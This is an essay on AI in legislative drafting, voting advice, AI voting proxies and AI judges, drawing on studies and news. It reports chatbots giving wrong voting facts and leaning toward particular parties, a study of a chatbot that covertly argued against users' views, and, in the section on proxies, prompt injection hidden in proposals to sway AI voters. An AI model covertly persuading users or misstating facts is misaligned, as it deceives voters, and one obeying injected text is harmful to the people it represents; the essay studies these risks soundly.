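Congress has far more staff than any state legislature, but this doesn't prevent copying. In May 2013 the *New York Times* reported that recommendations from Citigroup appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill on derivatives. The bill would have lifted most of the requirement that banks move some of their derivatives trading out of the units that benefit from federal deposit insurance. Two crucial paragraphs matched text Citigroup had prepared with other banks almost word for word, though legislators had made two words plural.

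The House passed the bill that October by 292 votes to 122, but the Senate never voted on it. In December 2014, very similar language became law in a spending bill that Congress had to pass to keep the government open. Warren and other opponents attacked the provision publicly, so many members knew what it did and where it came from. But they had to accept the whole package or risk a shutdown, which gave whoever assembled the package the same kind of power as Romer and Rosenthal's agenda-setter.

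### When legislators lose their experience

If inexperienced legislators depend more on other people's drafts, forcing out the experienced ones should move power away from legislators. From 1990 onward, about 20 American states adopted term limits for legislators, although courts or legislators later removed some of the limits.

In 1995 John Carey, Richard Niemi and Lynda Powell surveyed nearly 3,000 state legislators and found that term limits appeared to move power from majority party leaders to governors, and possibly to legislative staff. The survey recorded legislators' opinions about who had influence, before the limits had forced many members out. In his 2005 book on term limits, Thad Kousser measured power more directly, by how much legislatures changed governors' proposed budgets, and also found that legislatures lost power.

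The evidence on lobbyists is more mixed. Term limits bring in new members who need information, which lobbyists are happy to provide, but lobbyists lose the committee chairs they spent years getting to know. Governors have a simpler advantage, because their departments keep experienced officials when legislators have to leave.

These studies suggest that when legislators lose expertise, power goes to those who still have it. AI could make legislators less dependent on those people by quickly explaining the governor's budget to a first-term member. But over time it could also make them more dependent, by leaving long-serving members no better at drafting than beginners. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR in *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) that lawmakers who rely on AI may never learn to write laws at all.

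### How much control legislators kept

Members who write nothing can still choose which problems to take up. The senator in the airline example decided that delays deserved a law, and nobody else in the process had to agree. But members don't always make that choice themselves. Joe Haveman, a Republican who sponsored Michigan's version of the asbestos bill, said he didn't do it out of passion. "Somebody targeted me, and I had to do it," he said, explaining that the company needed the law in all 50 states.

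Scrutiny from opponents can make up for a sponsor's ignorance of a bill. Colorado state senator Jerry Sonnenberg twice introduced another ALEC bill, the Asbestos Transparency Act, which required patients to seek money from special trusts before they could sue a company. He relied on "my experts" to explain it. One of them, Mark Behrens, was a paid consultant to an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, which Sonnenberg said he hadn't known. But a Democratic legislator questioned Behrens about the bill's technical language and called it "a gift to defendants". Colorado's legislature rejected the bill in 2017 and 2018. Legislators introduced the bill in at least 32 states, and it became law in 12.

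Members can also amend bills. "There is rarely a bill that isn't amended," one of Gluck and Bressman's interviewees said, and the version that passes may look very different from the one the sponsor introduced. But amendments alone are weak evidence that members control the text, because lobbyists and staff write many of them too.

Voters can hold a legislator accountable for failing to represent them only if they find out about it, and a title like "Asbestos Transparency Act" doesn't help them do that. ALEC's chief marketing officer argued that voters will hold such legislators accountable at elections, but that threat is also weaker for members in their last permitted term. In a 2002 survey of legislators in all 50 states, Carey and colleagues found that those in chambers with term limits paid less attention to their own districts.

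A sceptic could conclude that legislators' authority was often already nominal. Murt put his name on 72 bills without asking who wrote them, and members of Congress vote based on summaries whose writers may want to persuade them. If so, AI drafting would replace one outside author with another and do little further harm to democracy.

The evidence suggests that legislators had real authority over bills that somebody with expertise opposed in public, as in Colorado, and much less over technical bills that nobody was watching. But copied text alone doesn't show that a legislator lost control. A conservative who wants fewer lawsuits may find that a model bill does exactly what he would have asked for. To show that the drafter was in control, we would need to know what the legislator would have wanted after an independent explanation. Murt's reconsideration of two of his 72 bills is among the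 few pieces of evidence on that.

### AI as the drafter

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT for an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He submitted the draft unchanged. All 36 councillors voted for it, and it took effect that November. Rosário waited until then to reveal that ChatGPT had written it. He told the Associated Press that the council wouldn't have voted on the proposal if he had said so earlier. Schneier and Sanders call it the first law written entirely by AI in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025).

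Rosário chose the issue, and his colleagues could have amended or rejected a short text about water meters. But ChatGPT contributed policy as well as wording. By Rosário's account, it proposed giving the city 30 days to replace a stolen meter and exempting the owner from water bills if the city missed the deadline. These terms could cost the city money, and the other councillors didn't know they came from ChatGPT rather than from a colleague, official or lobbyist.

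American legislators have been more open. NPR lists three who disclosed using AI to draft legislation: Clyde Vanel, a New York assemblyman, for a 2023 bill on tenants' access to rental agreements; Ro Khanna, a member of Congress, for parts of a federal bill the same year; and Alexander Kolodin, an Arizona state representative, for part of a 2024 bill on political deepfakes. Kolodin told the *Guardian* that he had used ChatGPT for the definition of a deepfake. That definition determined which videos the law covered.

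Most use of AI in legislatures probably goes undisclosed, because legislators and their staff rarely need permission. By the end of 2024, 20 percent of staff in US state legislatures reported using AI and another 40 percent were considering it, according to Schneier and Sanders. In September 2025 the US House of Representatives announced that it would offer Microsoft's Copilot to up to 6,000 staff. FiscalNote, a company with government clients, sells PolicyNote, a tool that tracks legislation, helps draft bills and forecasts whether they will pass. The forecasts could matter more than the drafting if legislators stop proposing bills that the tool rates as unlikely to pass.

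Italy's Chamber of Deputies presented a tool in July 2025 that helps its members write amendments. The French government built a language model to help it read parliament's many amendments. The model summarises each one and directs it to the right officials. Many legislators already vote from summaries, so a system that summarises bills could influence legislation as much as one that drafts it, and a rule about who writes the law would not cover the summarising system.

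Executives can use the same technology on laws already in force. Ohio has spent five years using AI to revise its administrative code, and the project's leaders present it as a way to delete millions of unnecessary words. Schneier and Sanders warn in *Democracy 2.0* that the same method could strip out every provision that burdens business, or every one that protects a particular group. A governor's office could do this by changing the AI's instructions, whereas with human staff it would have to persuade or replace many people, some of whom might object or talk to the press.

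The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to build a single database linking federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. AI will then track the laws' effects and regularly suggest changes. The government expects this to make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster. Rony Medaglia of Copenhagen Business School told the *Financial Times* that the country seemed to want AI to become a kind of co-legislator.

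Rosário told ChatGPT which problem to solve, whereas the Emirati system is meant to find the problems as well. Officials can still reject its suggestions, but they may come to consider only the changes it suggests. The UAE also lacks some of the checks that helped in Colorado, because its Federal National Council can debate federal bills but can't block them.

### Comparing AI with a lobbyist

Lobbyists have always given legislators free drafts, but only on subjects that somebody will pay for. No industry would have paid a lobbyist to write Rosário's ordinance. With AI, a state legislator with one assistant can now get a competent first draft on any subject. Schneier and Sanders argue that legislators may prefer this to a lobbyist's draft as long as the tool is trustworthy and under their exclusive control. That would give legislators more freedom to choose their issues, which is the part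 of the job that members of Congress have mostly kept.

Easy drafting causes more trouble for the legislature as a whole. The million bills that the newspapers searched average roughly 2,400 a year for each legislature. If AI doubled that number, members would have half as much time for each bill unless they also found a faster way to read. With AI, a lobbying group that once sent one model bill to 50 states can now send each state its own version, with local terms and examples.

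This would make borrowed text harder to trace. The *USA Today* algorithm depended on nearly identical wording. So does a tracker described in the National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills*, which lets reporters check whether language from one bill has appeared in other states. Both tools could miss fifty reworded versions of the same bill.

A legislator who knows that a bank wrote a bill on derivatives can ask what the bank gains and call a consumer group for the other side. Unlike a lobbyist, an AI system has no client, so its draft seems neutral even if the model's training, the vendor's instructions or the wording of a staff member's request made it favour one approach. Legislators often miss a lobbyist's interest too, as Sonnenberg did with Behrens. But a reporter could look up who paid Behrens, whereas nobody could look up why ChatGPT chose 30 days.

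The most important difference may be the number of suppliers. Lobbyists are numerous and often want opposite things. Murt's 72 bills came from ALEC, its liberal counterparts and others. Most AI drafting tools rely on models from a handful of companies. If those models share a tendency, such as leaving details to agencies, it could appear in bills from both parties and in every state. Even though each legislator would have chosen her own issue, laws would become more alike without anyone having decided that they should. A legislature could ask for a second draft from a different company's model, but models from different companies made similar errors in the forecasting studies, which suggests that this may help less than consulting an opposing lobbyist.

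Human drafters have a poor record on mistakes and prejudice, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that AI might reduce both in lawmaking. He also worried that legislators who rely on it too much will stop thinking problems through. Laws could become better written while fewer legislators understand them.

### The Krell proposal

Maggy Krell, a Democrat who represents parts of Sacramento in the California Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 to stop AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. It would be part of Article IV of the state constitution, which covers the legislature. It would need approval from two-thirds of each chamber (54 of 80 Assembly members and 27 of 40 senators) and then from voters. Krell chose an amendment over an ordinary bill because she wants voters to discuss what role AI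 should have.

Krell told NPR that her amendment would invalidate a law if AI had replaced human decision-making in its creation. Legislators could still use AI for research and analysis, and the amendment would not ban AI drafting outright. Some coverage got this wrong. The summary at the top of Focal News' *California Assemblymember Maggy Krell Proposes Constitutional Amendment to Bar AI From Replacing* (2026) said that the amendment would invalidate any law "found to have been drafted by a machine". Even NPR's story appeared on the website of WCBE, an Ohio radio station, with a photo caption that described a ban on using AI tools to draft legislation. Such a ban would clearly void Rosário's ordinance, but the ordinance might survive under Krell's description because he chose the issue and 36 people voted for the result.

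Krell didn't explain how anyone would show that AI had replaced human decision-making. Calo told NPR that a rule against using AI has to define precisely which uses it forbids and who must obey it. Krell's proposal is clear about the penalty but not about how much a human must do to avoid it.

It is also unclear whose decision counts. A California bill needs at least 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate. If the sponsor pastes in an AI draft without reading it, but a committee examines the bill and most members understand it, humans have arguably still made the decision. If a vote alone counts as a human decision, no law could fail the test, because only humans vote. A stricter test would require some number of members to understand the bill, but many laws written by people would fail it.

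A court would struggle to apply the stricter test because it would need to know what members read and how their staff used AI. Courts traditionally refuse to examine legislators' motives, much as the Chubut court protected a judge's deliberation. In 1892 the US Supreme Court held that when the presiding officers of both houses have signed a bill, courts must accept that Congress passed it. Many states follow a similar rule. A constitutional amendment could make an exception, but Krell would have to write one. Without it, the evidence would probably come from accidents, such as a chatbot's phrase left in the text, or from a staff member who disclosed the use of AI.

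The proposal would also treat AI more strictly than lobbyists. A court might strike down a law that a chatbot wrote and members passed unread, but the same law would be valid if an airline's lawyer had written it. Krell could defend the difference by arguing that "human experience" is essential to good lawmaking, as she told NPR, and that a reporter can at least name the lawyer. Voters may share her instinct. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, faced a public backlash in October 2026 after he cited Google's Gemini to support his position on who may attend cabinet meetings. But a rule meant to make legislators think would do more if it also covered bills they accept unread from other people.

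Invalidating the law would also harm people who had no part in drafting it. Tenants who relied on a new right to see their rental agreements could lose it because of how an assemblyman's office had drafted the bill, and a landlord who wanted to avoid the law would have a reason to look for signs of AI in it. The legislature could pass the same text again after a proper debate, but tenants would not have the right until it did.

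## Voters: the personal vote, voting advice applications and AI proxies

Legislators vote in public, so a reporter can ask them whether they read the bill. Voters fill in their ballots in secret and don't have to give reasons. The law can control who casts a vote, but it has little control over how that person chose. A vote copied from a chatbot's suggestions is as valid as one cast after a month of reading manifestos.

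Nobody can hold voters responsible for their choices either, so a rule that voters must be human has to serve other purposes. It helps losers accept the result and gives ordinary people a share of power that doesn't depend on their being useful to the state.

### What makes a vote personal

Germany's federal election law allows people to vote only once and only personally, and expressly forbids voting through a representative. Voters who cannot read or who have a disability may bring a helper, but the helper may give only technical assistance in expressing a choice the voter has already made and stated. A helper who fills in the ballot without such a choice commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

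Few human-only rules go as far as the German rule, which requires the decision itself to be the voter's. But it applies only to helpers, so a voter who needs no help can bring a list written by her brother, her union or a chatbot and copy it out.

Other countries allow proxies, people who vote on someone else's behalf, but limit how many votes each can cast. A Dutch proxy can cast up to two extra votes and must cast them together with his own. In France a proxy can act for one person who made the arrangement in France, or for two if at least one made it abroad. A British proxy can act for up to four people, but no more than two of them can be ordinary voters living in the UK. All three countries require the proxy to be eligible to vote himself, which excludes software.

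An absent voter usually can't check how her proxy voted, because the ballot is secret. Limits on how many people one proxy can vote for keep the damage small if the proxy ignores their wishes. An AI system that voted for a million people would remove that safeguard, even if it were more honest than the average human proxy.

### Companies that vote

By 2023, the Delaware towns of Fenwick Island, Henlopen Acres and Dagsboro let companies and trusts that owned property there vote in local elections through a person they authorised. The city of Seaford asked for the same power that year, but the state legislature didn't approve it. In a 2018 referendum in Newark, another Delaware city, which then allowed company voting, one property manager voted 31 times, once for each company he represented. The city later changed its rules.

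Businesses in the City of London, the capital's financial district, appoint voters for its local elections. A firm with fewer than ten workers there can appoint one voter. A firm with ten to 50 workers can appoint one voter for every five, and a larger firm can appoint ten, plus one for every 50 workers beyond the first 50. A bank with 500 workers can therefore appoint 19. The rest of the UK abolished business voting in 1969.

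In Delaware the company holds the vote and a person delivers it, whereas in the City the firm chooses people who then vote in secret, so it can't find out whether they followed its wishes. Software running a company that owned a beach house in Fenwick Island could in effect choose a candidate and have a person hand in the ballot. Laws that deny AI legal personhood wouldn't prevent this, because the company would be the voter.

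### How voting advice applications rank parties

A voting advice application compares a user's answers to policy questions with the parties' positions and ranks the parties by how well they match. The Dutch StemWijzer began in 1989 as a booklet with 60 statements. People completed its online version almost 7 million times before the 2017 election, in which about 10.5 million voted. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education, recorded about 26 million uses before the 2025 election, in which nearly 50 million voted. Some people use these tools more than once, so the number of users is lower than the number of uses.

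The Wahl-O-Mat gives a party two points for the same answer as the user, one if either of them is neutral and the other isn't, and none if they disagree. A user with three questions and two parties might get this result:

| Statement | Voter | Party X | X's points | Party Y | Y's points |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Raise the minimum wage | Agree | Agree | 2 | Neutral | 1 |
| Build more motorways | Disagree | Disagree | 2 | Agree | 0 |
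| Ban private fireworks | Agree | Disagree | 0 | Agree | 2 |
| Total out of 6 | | | 4 (67%) | | 3 (50%) |

Party X comes first, but the voter can double a statement's points by marking it as important. If she does this for the fireworks statement, X has 4 points out of 8 (50 percent) and Y has 5 (62.5 percent), so Y comes first although her opinions have not changed.

The choice of questions can matter even more, so the people who pick them set the agenda even though they never see her ballot. Suppose the tool's makers had replaced the motorway question with one about lowering the voting age, on which she agrees with Y and disagrees with X. Without extra weights, X would score 33 percent and Y 83 percent.

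The Wahl-O-Mat's makers deal with this in public. An editorial team that includes young voters and academics drafts the statements, the parties supply their own answers, and the agency publishes the formula. Parties that are put at a disadvantage can therefore object. In May 2019 the small party Volt complained that users could compare their answers with only eight parties at a time, which it said favoured well-known ones. A court in Cologne ordered the agency to stop offering the tool in that form, but the two sides settled and the tool returned before the European election.

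Voting advice applications seem to affect voters. A 2021 meta-analysis by Simon Munzert and Sebastian Ramirez-Ruiz pooled 55 estimates from 22 studies and found that users were more likely to report voting and to change their choice of party. The evidence that they learned more about the issues was weaker. The estimates depended heavily on the type of study. Simple comparisons of users with non-users tend to exaggerate the effect, because people who seek out these applications were probably going to vote anyway.

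### Chatbots as voting advisers

Chatbots reach people who would never use the Wahl-O-Mat. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that millions of Americans turned to AI for information about the November midterms, and that chatbots recommended candidates and got voting facts wrong. Two years earlier, OpenAI had said it instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, even when users asked.

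In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with StemWijzer and a similar tool, Kieskompas. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 percent of cases, and that one chatbot did so in over 80 percent. Some parties almost never came first, even when the user's answers exactly matched their positions. The centrist D66, which won the most votes a week later, also rarely came first.

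Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested the newer Gemini 3 Flash on 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 election. Each had told a survey where they stood on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate policy, on scales from 1 to 11, and how important each issue was to them, from 1 to 5. The researchers gave Gemini only these answers and asked it to name a party for each person. They then scored every party with a formula like those in voting advice applications:

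congruence = −(w₁|x₁ − z₁| + w₂|x₂ − z₂| + w₃|x₃ − z₃|).

Here x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position according to political scientists, and w is the issue's importance to the voter. A perfect match scores zero. A two-point gap between voter and party lowers the score by 10 on an issue of importance 5, but by only 2 on an issue of importance 1.

Just over half of the voters would have voted for a party closer to their own stated views if they had followed Gemini. For just over a third, Gemini named the party they had voted for, and about 12 percent would have ended up further away. The average gain was 7.84 points, or about 1.5 steps on the scale for an issue of the highest importance. The gain was 43 percent larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. Atkinson and Saproza note that existing voting advice applications mostly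 attract young, educated people who already follow politics, so chatbots might help people those tools miss.

These gains cover only three issues. Someone who voted for a party because she trusted its leader or wanted to keep another party out didn't necessarily make a mistake.

Gemini also erred in favor of the far-right AfD. It recommended the party to 29 percent of the sample, while the formula matched 19 percent with it. Gemini recommended the left-wing Die Linke to fewer than 2 percent, compared with the formula's 5 percent, and hardly ever named the BSW, a small party that combines left-wing economics with opposition to immigration. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people the formula had matched with other parties on the right. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the training data, or that Gemini placed the parties differently from the experts,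 but they couldn't tell which.

A lean of this size could affect an election even if it changed only a minority of votes. If one German voter in ten followed Gemini instead of the formula, and the sample were typical, the AfD would gain about one percentage point, or some 500,000 votes. The BSW missed the 5 percent threshold for entering parliament in 2025 by fewer than 10,000 votes. When the Wahl-O-Mat disadvantaged small parties, one of them could challenge its eight-party limit in court, but the BSW would have trouble even finding out that Gemini rarely recommended it.

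Before the Dutch local elections of March 2026, people set up websites that used language models to match voters with local parties, and some of the sites recommended parties that weren't standing. The interior minister told the lower house that no Dutch authority had the power to act against unreliable AI voting aids, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker* (2026). The creator of one site, keus.nl, took it offline himself. The EU's AI Act classifies systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, but the minister said that existing national law gave him little power over general chatbots that people use for voting advice. The government had until then stayed out of voting aids to remain neutral in elections, but the minister was looking into whether it could and should take a role.

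### Persuasion in one conversation and over eight weeks

An adviser can misinform a voter about which party fits her views, or it can change those views. In 2024, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues concluded in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* that, in the experiments available at the time, language models wrote political messages about as well as people did, and tailoring the messages to each reader hadn't measurably helped.

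Models have since improved. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least, so a campaign's results would depend on which company's model it used. Smithsonian Magazine reports that in experiments before real elections, chatbots moved voters' ratings of candidates by more than two points in the United States and by about ten points in Canada and Poland.

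In those experiments, people agreed to a conversation with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, a second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

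After eight weeks, the covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Much of the gap probably comes from exposure. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Survey experiments guarantee the first step because participants have to sit through the conversation. But someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and work emails may rarely mention the policy, and when she doesn't, the chatbot has to put its argument in an answer about something else.

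The persuasive effect also depends on when it is measured. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI shifted people's views by 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation, while human experts shifted them by 7.3. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, AI's effect had dropped to 1.9 points, and they could no longer detect the human experts' effect.

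The two reductions multiply. If only one person in five would choose to have a persuasive conversation that moves opinion by 21 points, the average effect on the whole population is 4.2 points. If about a seventh of that lasts, as in the second experiment, 0.6 points remain. The one-in-five figure is invented, but the calculation shows how a very persuasive chatbot could have little effect on an electorate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise argues that the large effects in studies haven't carried over to the real world. That is weaker evidence than the eight-week experiment, because a shift of a point or two among millions of voters would be hard to trace to chatbots.

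Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of chatbot persuasion, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. But a voter who asks which party to choose starts that conversation herself, often close to election day, when the effect has little time to fade. The finding is therefore less reassuring about people who want advice on how to vote than about covert influence on people who are thinking about other things.

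### AI proxies

An AI proxy goes further than an adviser by casting a person's vote for her, or by preparing one that counts unless she changes it. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving every citizen a software representative, an idea he called augmented democracy. Each person would pick an algorithm from an open marketplace, train it on information about herself, and either let it vote automatically or have it ask for her approval each time.

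Hidalgo argues that elections bundle issues, so a voter who likes one party's tax policy and another's schools policy has to choose one whole programme. Direct votes on each issue would solve this, but few people have time to study hundreds of proposals a year. An AI proxy given a voter's views could study them and vote on her behalf.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes a test of this with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had chosen between random pairs of policies drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on some of these choices and used them to predict others. The models predicted better than a simple rule that left-wing people always prefer Lula's policies and right-wing people Bolsonaro's, so they had learned something about individuals' preferences that the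 rule misses.

The models were still often wrong. In an early version of the study, from 2024, they judged 69 to 76 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were also more accurate for liberal and college-educated participants than for others. The models included GPT-3.5 and small versions of Llama, which are far weaker than today's models, so a new test would probably find higher accuracy. It is harder to predict whether the gap between groups would also be smaller.

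*Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) points out that decisions like these have no correct answer apart from what the person wants, a difficulty that better models won't remove. Researchers can check a proxy only against choices that people make themselves, so if someone stops making those choices, nobody can tell how accurate their proxy still is.

No country lets AI proxies vote in public elections, but shareholders already delegate much of their voting. According to the law professor Paul Rose, 114 institutional investors followed one of two advisory firms' recommendations more than 99.5 percent of the time in 2020. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business replaced such firms with an in-house AI tool, Proxy IQ, for its votes at American companies, using it to analyse more than 3,000 annual meetings. JPMorgan still casts the votes and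 is accountable to its clients for them. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) considers AI representatives for shareholders themselves.

Members of blockchain organisations vote with digital tokens on how to spend shared funds or change shared software. These organisations have an even stronger reason to delegate voting, because often only 15 to 25 percent of members vote. The Near Foundation, which supports a blockchain network, said in October 2025 that it was developing "digital twins" that would learn members' preferences and vote on their behalf. A member who dislikes the results can sell her tokens and leave, which a citizen can't easily do.

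### When errors cancel out and when they don't

Suppose a million citizens all use AI proxies in a choice between A and B. In truth 52 percent want A and 48 percent want B. If the proxies get 5 percent of each side wrong, 26,000 of A's supporters end up voting for B and 24,000 of B's supporters end up voting for A. Most of the errors cancel out, and A wins with 51.8 percent. If the proxies make the same error only with A's supporters, nothing cancels out:

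| Proxies' errors | Votes for A | Votes for B | Wrong votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 520,000 | 480,000 | 0 |
| 5% of each side | 518,000 | 482,000 | 50,000 |
| 5% of A's supporters only | 494,000 | 506,000 | 26,000 |

A now gets 49.4 percent and loses, although the proxies made barely half as many mistakes. In general, if p is A's true share, a the error rate among A's supporters and b the error rate among B's, then A's share of the vote is

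p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

When the error rates for A's and B's supporters are equal and below 50 percent, A's lead shrinks but its expected share stays above half. Proxies that were wrong 24 percent of the time, like the better Brazilian models, would still leave A with 51 percent. But if they were wrong for 30 percent of A's supporters and 24 percent of B's, A would get 47.9 percent. Voters would therefore most need to know whether the error rates differed between the two groups, which a company's advertised average accuracy would not show.

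Ordinary voters also make mistakes, but for many different reasons, so their mistakes cancel out more often. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so an error like Gemini's lean towards the AfD doesn't cancel out. Rival proxies from different makers would help only if their models leaned in different directions.

Letting voters change the proxy's choice before it counts would also help. In the case where A wrongly loses, voters would have to correct a little over 6,000 of the 26,000 wrong votes, or about 23 percent, to restore the right result. That seems feasible for a presidential election, where most people know whom they want. Voters are less likely to correct that many on the fortieth question of the month, because a busy person's vote counts even if they do nothing, and the officials and doctors who signed off on machine recommendations often didn't look at them.

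### The case for proxies

Elections already serve many people poorly. Switzerland holds national votes up to four times a year, and usually fewer than half of eligible voters take part. In most democracies, young and poor people vote less than older and richer people, so politicians have less reason to listen to them. An AI proxy would let someone who works two jobs have as much influence as a retired lawyer who reads every pamphlet.

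One vote is also very unlikely to change a result, so even a conscientious citizen has little reason to spend ten hours studying a pension reform. The effort of studying proposals also leads a minister to approve those her adviser makes, but a voter has far less influence over the outcome. If a voter would otherwise guess or stay at home, an AI proxy that gets her view right three times out of four may represent her better than she would represent herself.

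Proxies could also let people vote on more questions. If a careful vote takes ten minutes of reading, 300 questions a year would take 50 hours. A proxy could handle all of them and ask the voter only about the five where it was least certain or where she cared most. Citizens could then decide matters that they now leave to legislators. Staff, lobbyists and, increasingly, AI tools write much of what those legislators vote on.

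Much of this benefit is available without letting a proxy cast a binding vote. Gudiño-Rosero reports that predictions from language models, combined with a random sample of participants, estimated the whole group's views better than the sample alone. A parliament could use such estimates as a better opinion poll and still make the decision itself. That would give citizens less power than Hidalgo wants, but a biased estimate would do less harm because legislators could reject it.

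### Secrecy, manipulation and forming a view

A proxy needs detailed information about its user's politics, which a secret ballot hides. Its records would interest employers, governments, violent partners and anyone who wanted to buy votes. Encryption could keep some of them out, but keeping votes secret conflicts with letting voters check them. A voter who can look up how her proxy voted can also show the result to a vote-buyer or to a husband who insists on seeing it. If she can't look it up, she has to trust the company that made the proxy.

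In 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court held that the country's voting computers were unconstitutional because ordinary citizens couldn't check the essential steps of the election without special technical knowledge. Those computers only recorded choices that people had made. A language model that also made the choice would have much more trouble meeting that standard, since even its developers can't fully explain why it picked one option.

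Campaigners can also target the proxies themselves. If millions of proxies read a proposal before voting on it, whoever writes the proposal can include wording designed to influence the software. Security researchers call hidden or disguised instructions of this kind prompt injection. Gudiño-Rosero used data from a 2023 British experiment to simulate such attacks on language models that summarised people's opinions into a joint statement. The attacks' success depended on the balance of opinion in the group and on the attacker's rhetoric. Training and filters can make models more resistant, but a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the rest, whereas a campaigner has to mislead each human voter separately.

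Better technology can't overcome the objection that a proxy predicts a person's choice from what she thought before. People often have no opinion on a question until they have to decide it. A voter may start out against a new prison in her town, hear from the officers who would work there and change her mind. Her proxy would have voted on her old view, or on the average view of people like her. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives carry out the debate too.

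Many voters never do this kind of thinking now, and they keep their votes. But German law treats voting as part of a conversation between citizens and the state. In 2019 the Constitutional Court struck down a ban on voting by people under full legal guardianship. It said that exclusion could be justified only for people who were insufficiently able to take part in that conversation, and the ban failed partly because it didn't identify them reliably. The judges were protecting human voters, but their reasoning also explains why an accurate prediction of someone's vote might not be a substitute for it.

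A referendum campaign gives people a reason to argue with their neighbours and politicians a reason to explain themselves. If most votes came from proxies, campaigners would gain more from studying the software than from holding town hall meetings. A citizen could still switch off her proxy and cast her own vote, but after ten years of automatic votes she would have less practice at judging proposals, and fewer people around her would be discussing them.

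## Judges and juries: the case for a human court and what current rules secure

Unlike voters, judges usually have to publish their reasons, so anyone can compare a judge's opinion with a machine's and ask which is better.

### Arguments for and against a human judge

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, proposed in 2019 to test AI judges through a contest. An AI program and, say, ten ordinary human judges would write opinions in the same cases. Expert evaluators, who wouldn't know which opinions were the program's, would rank them by how persuasive they were. If the program did at least as well as the average human, Volokh would accept it as a judge. He didn't think it mattered how the program reached its results, because nobody can observe how human judges reach theirs either.

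A persuasive opinion can still be wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. On average the models got 72 percent of the facts right but less than 40 percent of the legal reasoning. The human examiners warned that a model's answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully," and a language model that graded the same exam gave marks substantially different from theirs. Today's models would probably do much better, but Volokh's contest would still need evaluators who check each opinion against the case file, because otherwise the most polished opinion would win.

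Aziz Huq, of the University of Chicago, asked in 2020 whether people should have a right to a human decision. He considered whether human decisions are more accurate, whether people need a human to hear them and give them reasons, whether machines fail to treat people as individuals, and whether machine decisions harm society more widely. He found that none of these concerns justified a general right. In his view, a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" would usually protect people better. Under that right, people could go to court to enforce standards of accuracy, equal treatment and privacy.

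In a bail case, Huq's right could be worth more to a defendant than having a human judge. He could demand evidence that the software doesn't overestimate the risk for people like him, which he could hardly demand about a judge. Most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' bail study also did worse than the algorithm. But testing whether a system is well calibrated requires comparing its predictions with outcomes. A court can find out whether released defendants came back for trial, but it can't find out in the same way whether a police officer used reasonable force or whether a burglar deserved three years in prison instead of two.

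In 2019, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be open to being judged. Their defense of human judgment didn't rely on accuracy, because they expected machines to become more accurate than people. A juror who convicts someone of theft could one day be the defendant, and knowing this should affect how she judges. An AI system can't go to prison or lose its children. They concluded that the legal system will be ready for robot judges once robots also stand trial.

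Better software cannot defeat this argument, but judges seldom end up in the position of the people they judge. A federal judge with a lifetime salary is unlikely to face eviction, and judges are immune from most lawsuits over their rulings. The argument also requires more than a human signature, because if a judge signs an AI draft without reading it, no one who could stand trial has judged the defendant.

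### Whether people would accept an AI judge

In two experiments published in 2022, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested public attitudes by asking participants to read about court proceedings and rate their fairness. Participants rated human judges as fairer than AI judges, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand. They mainly doubted whether the AI would get the answer right and consider the case thoroughly, and worried less about whether it would understand the litigant's point of view.

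These results give Brennan-Marquez and Henderson little support, because the results suggest that people prefer human judges partly because they expect them to be more competent. If so, acceptance of AI judges could grow as the software improves. But the participants were rating other people's cases, and someone who has just lost custody of a child might care more about who made the decision.

### Posner and Saran's experiments

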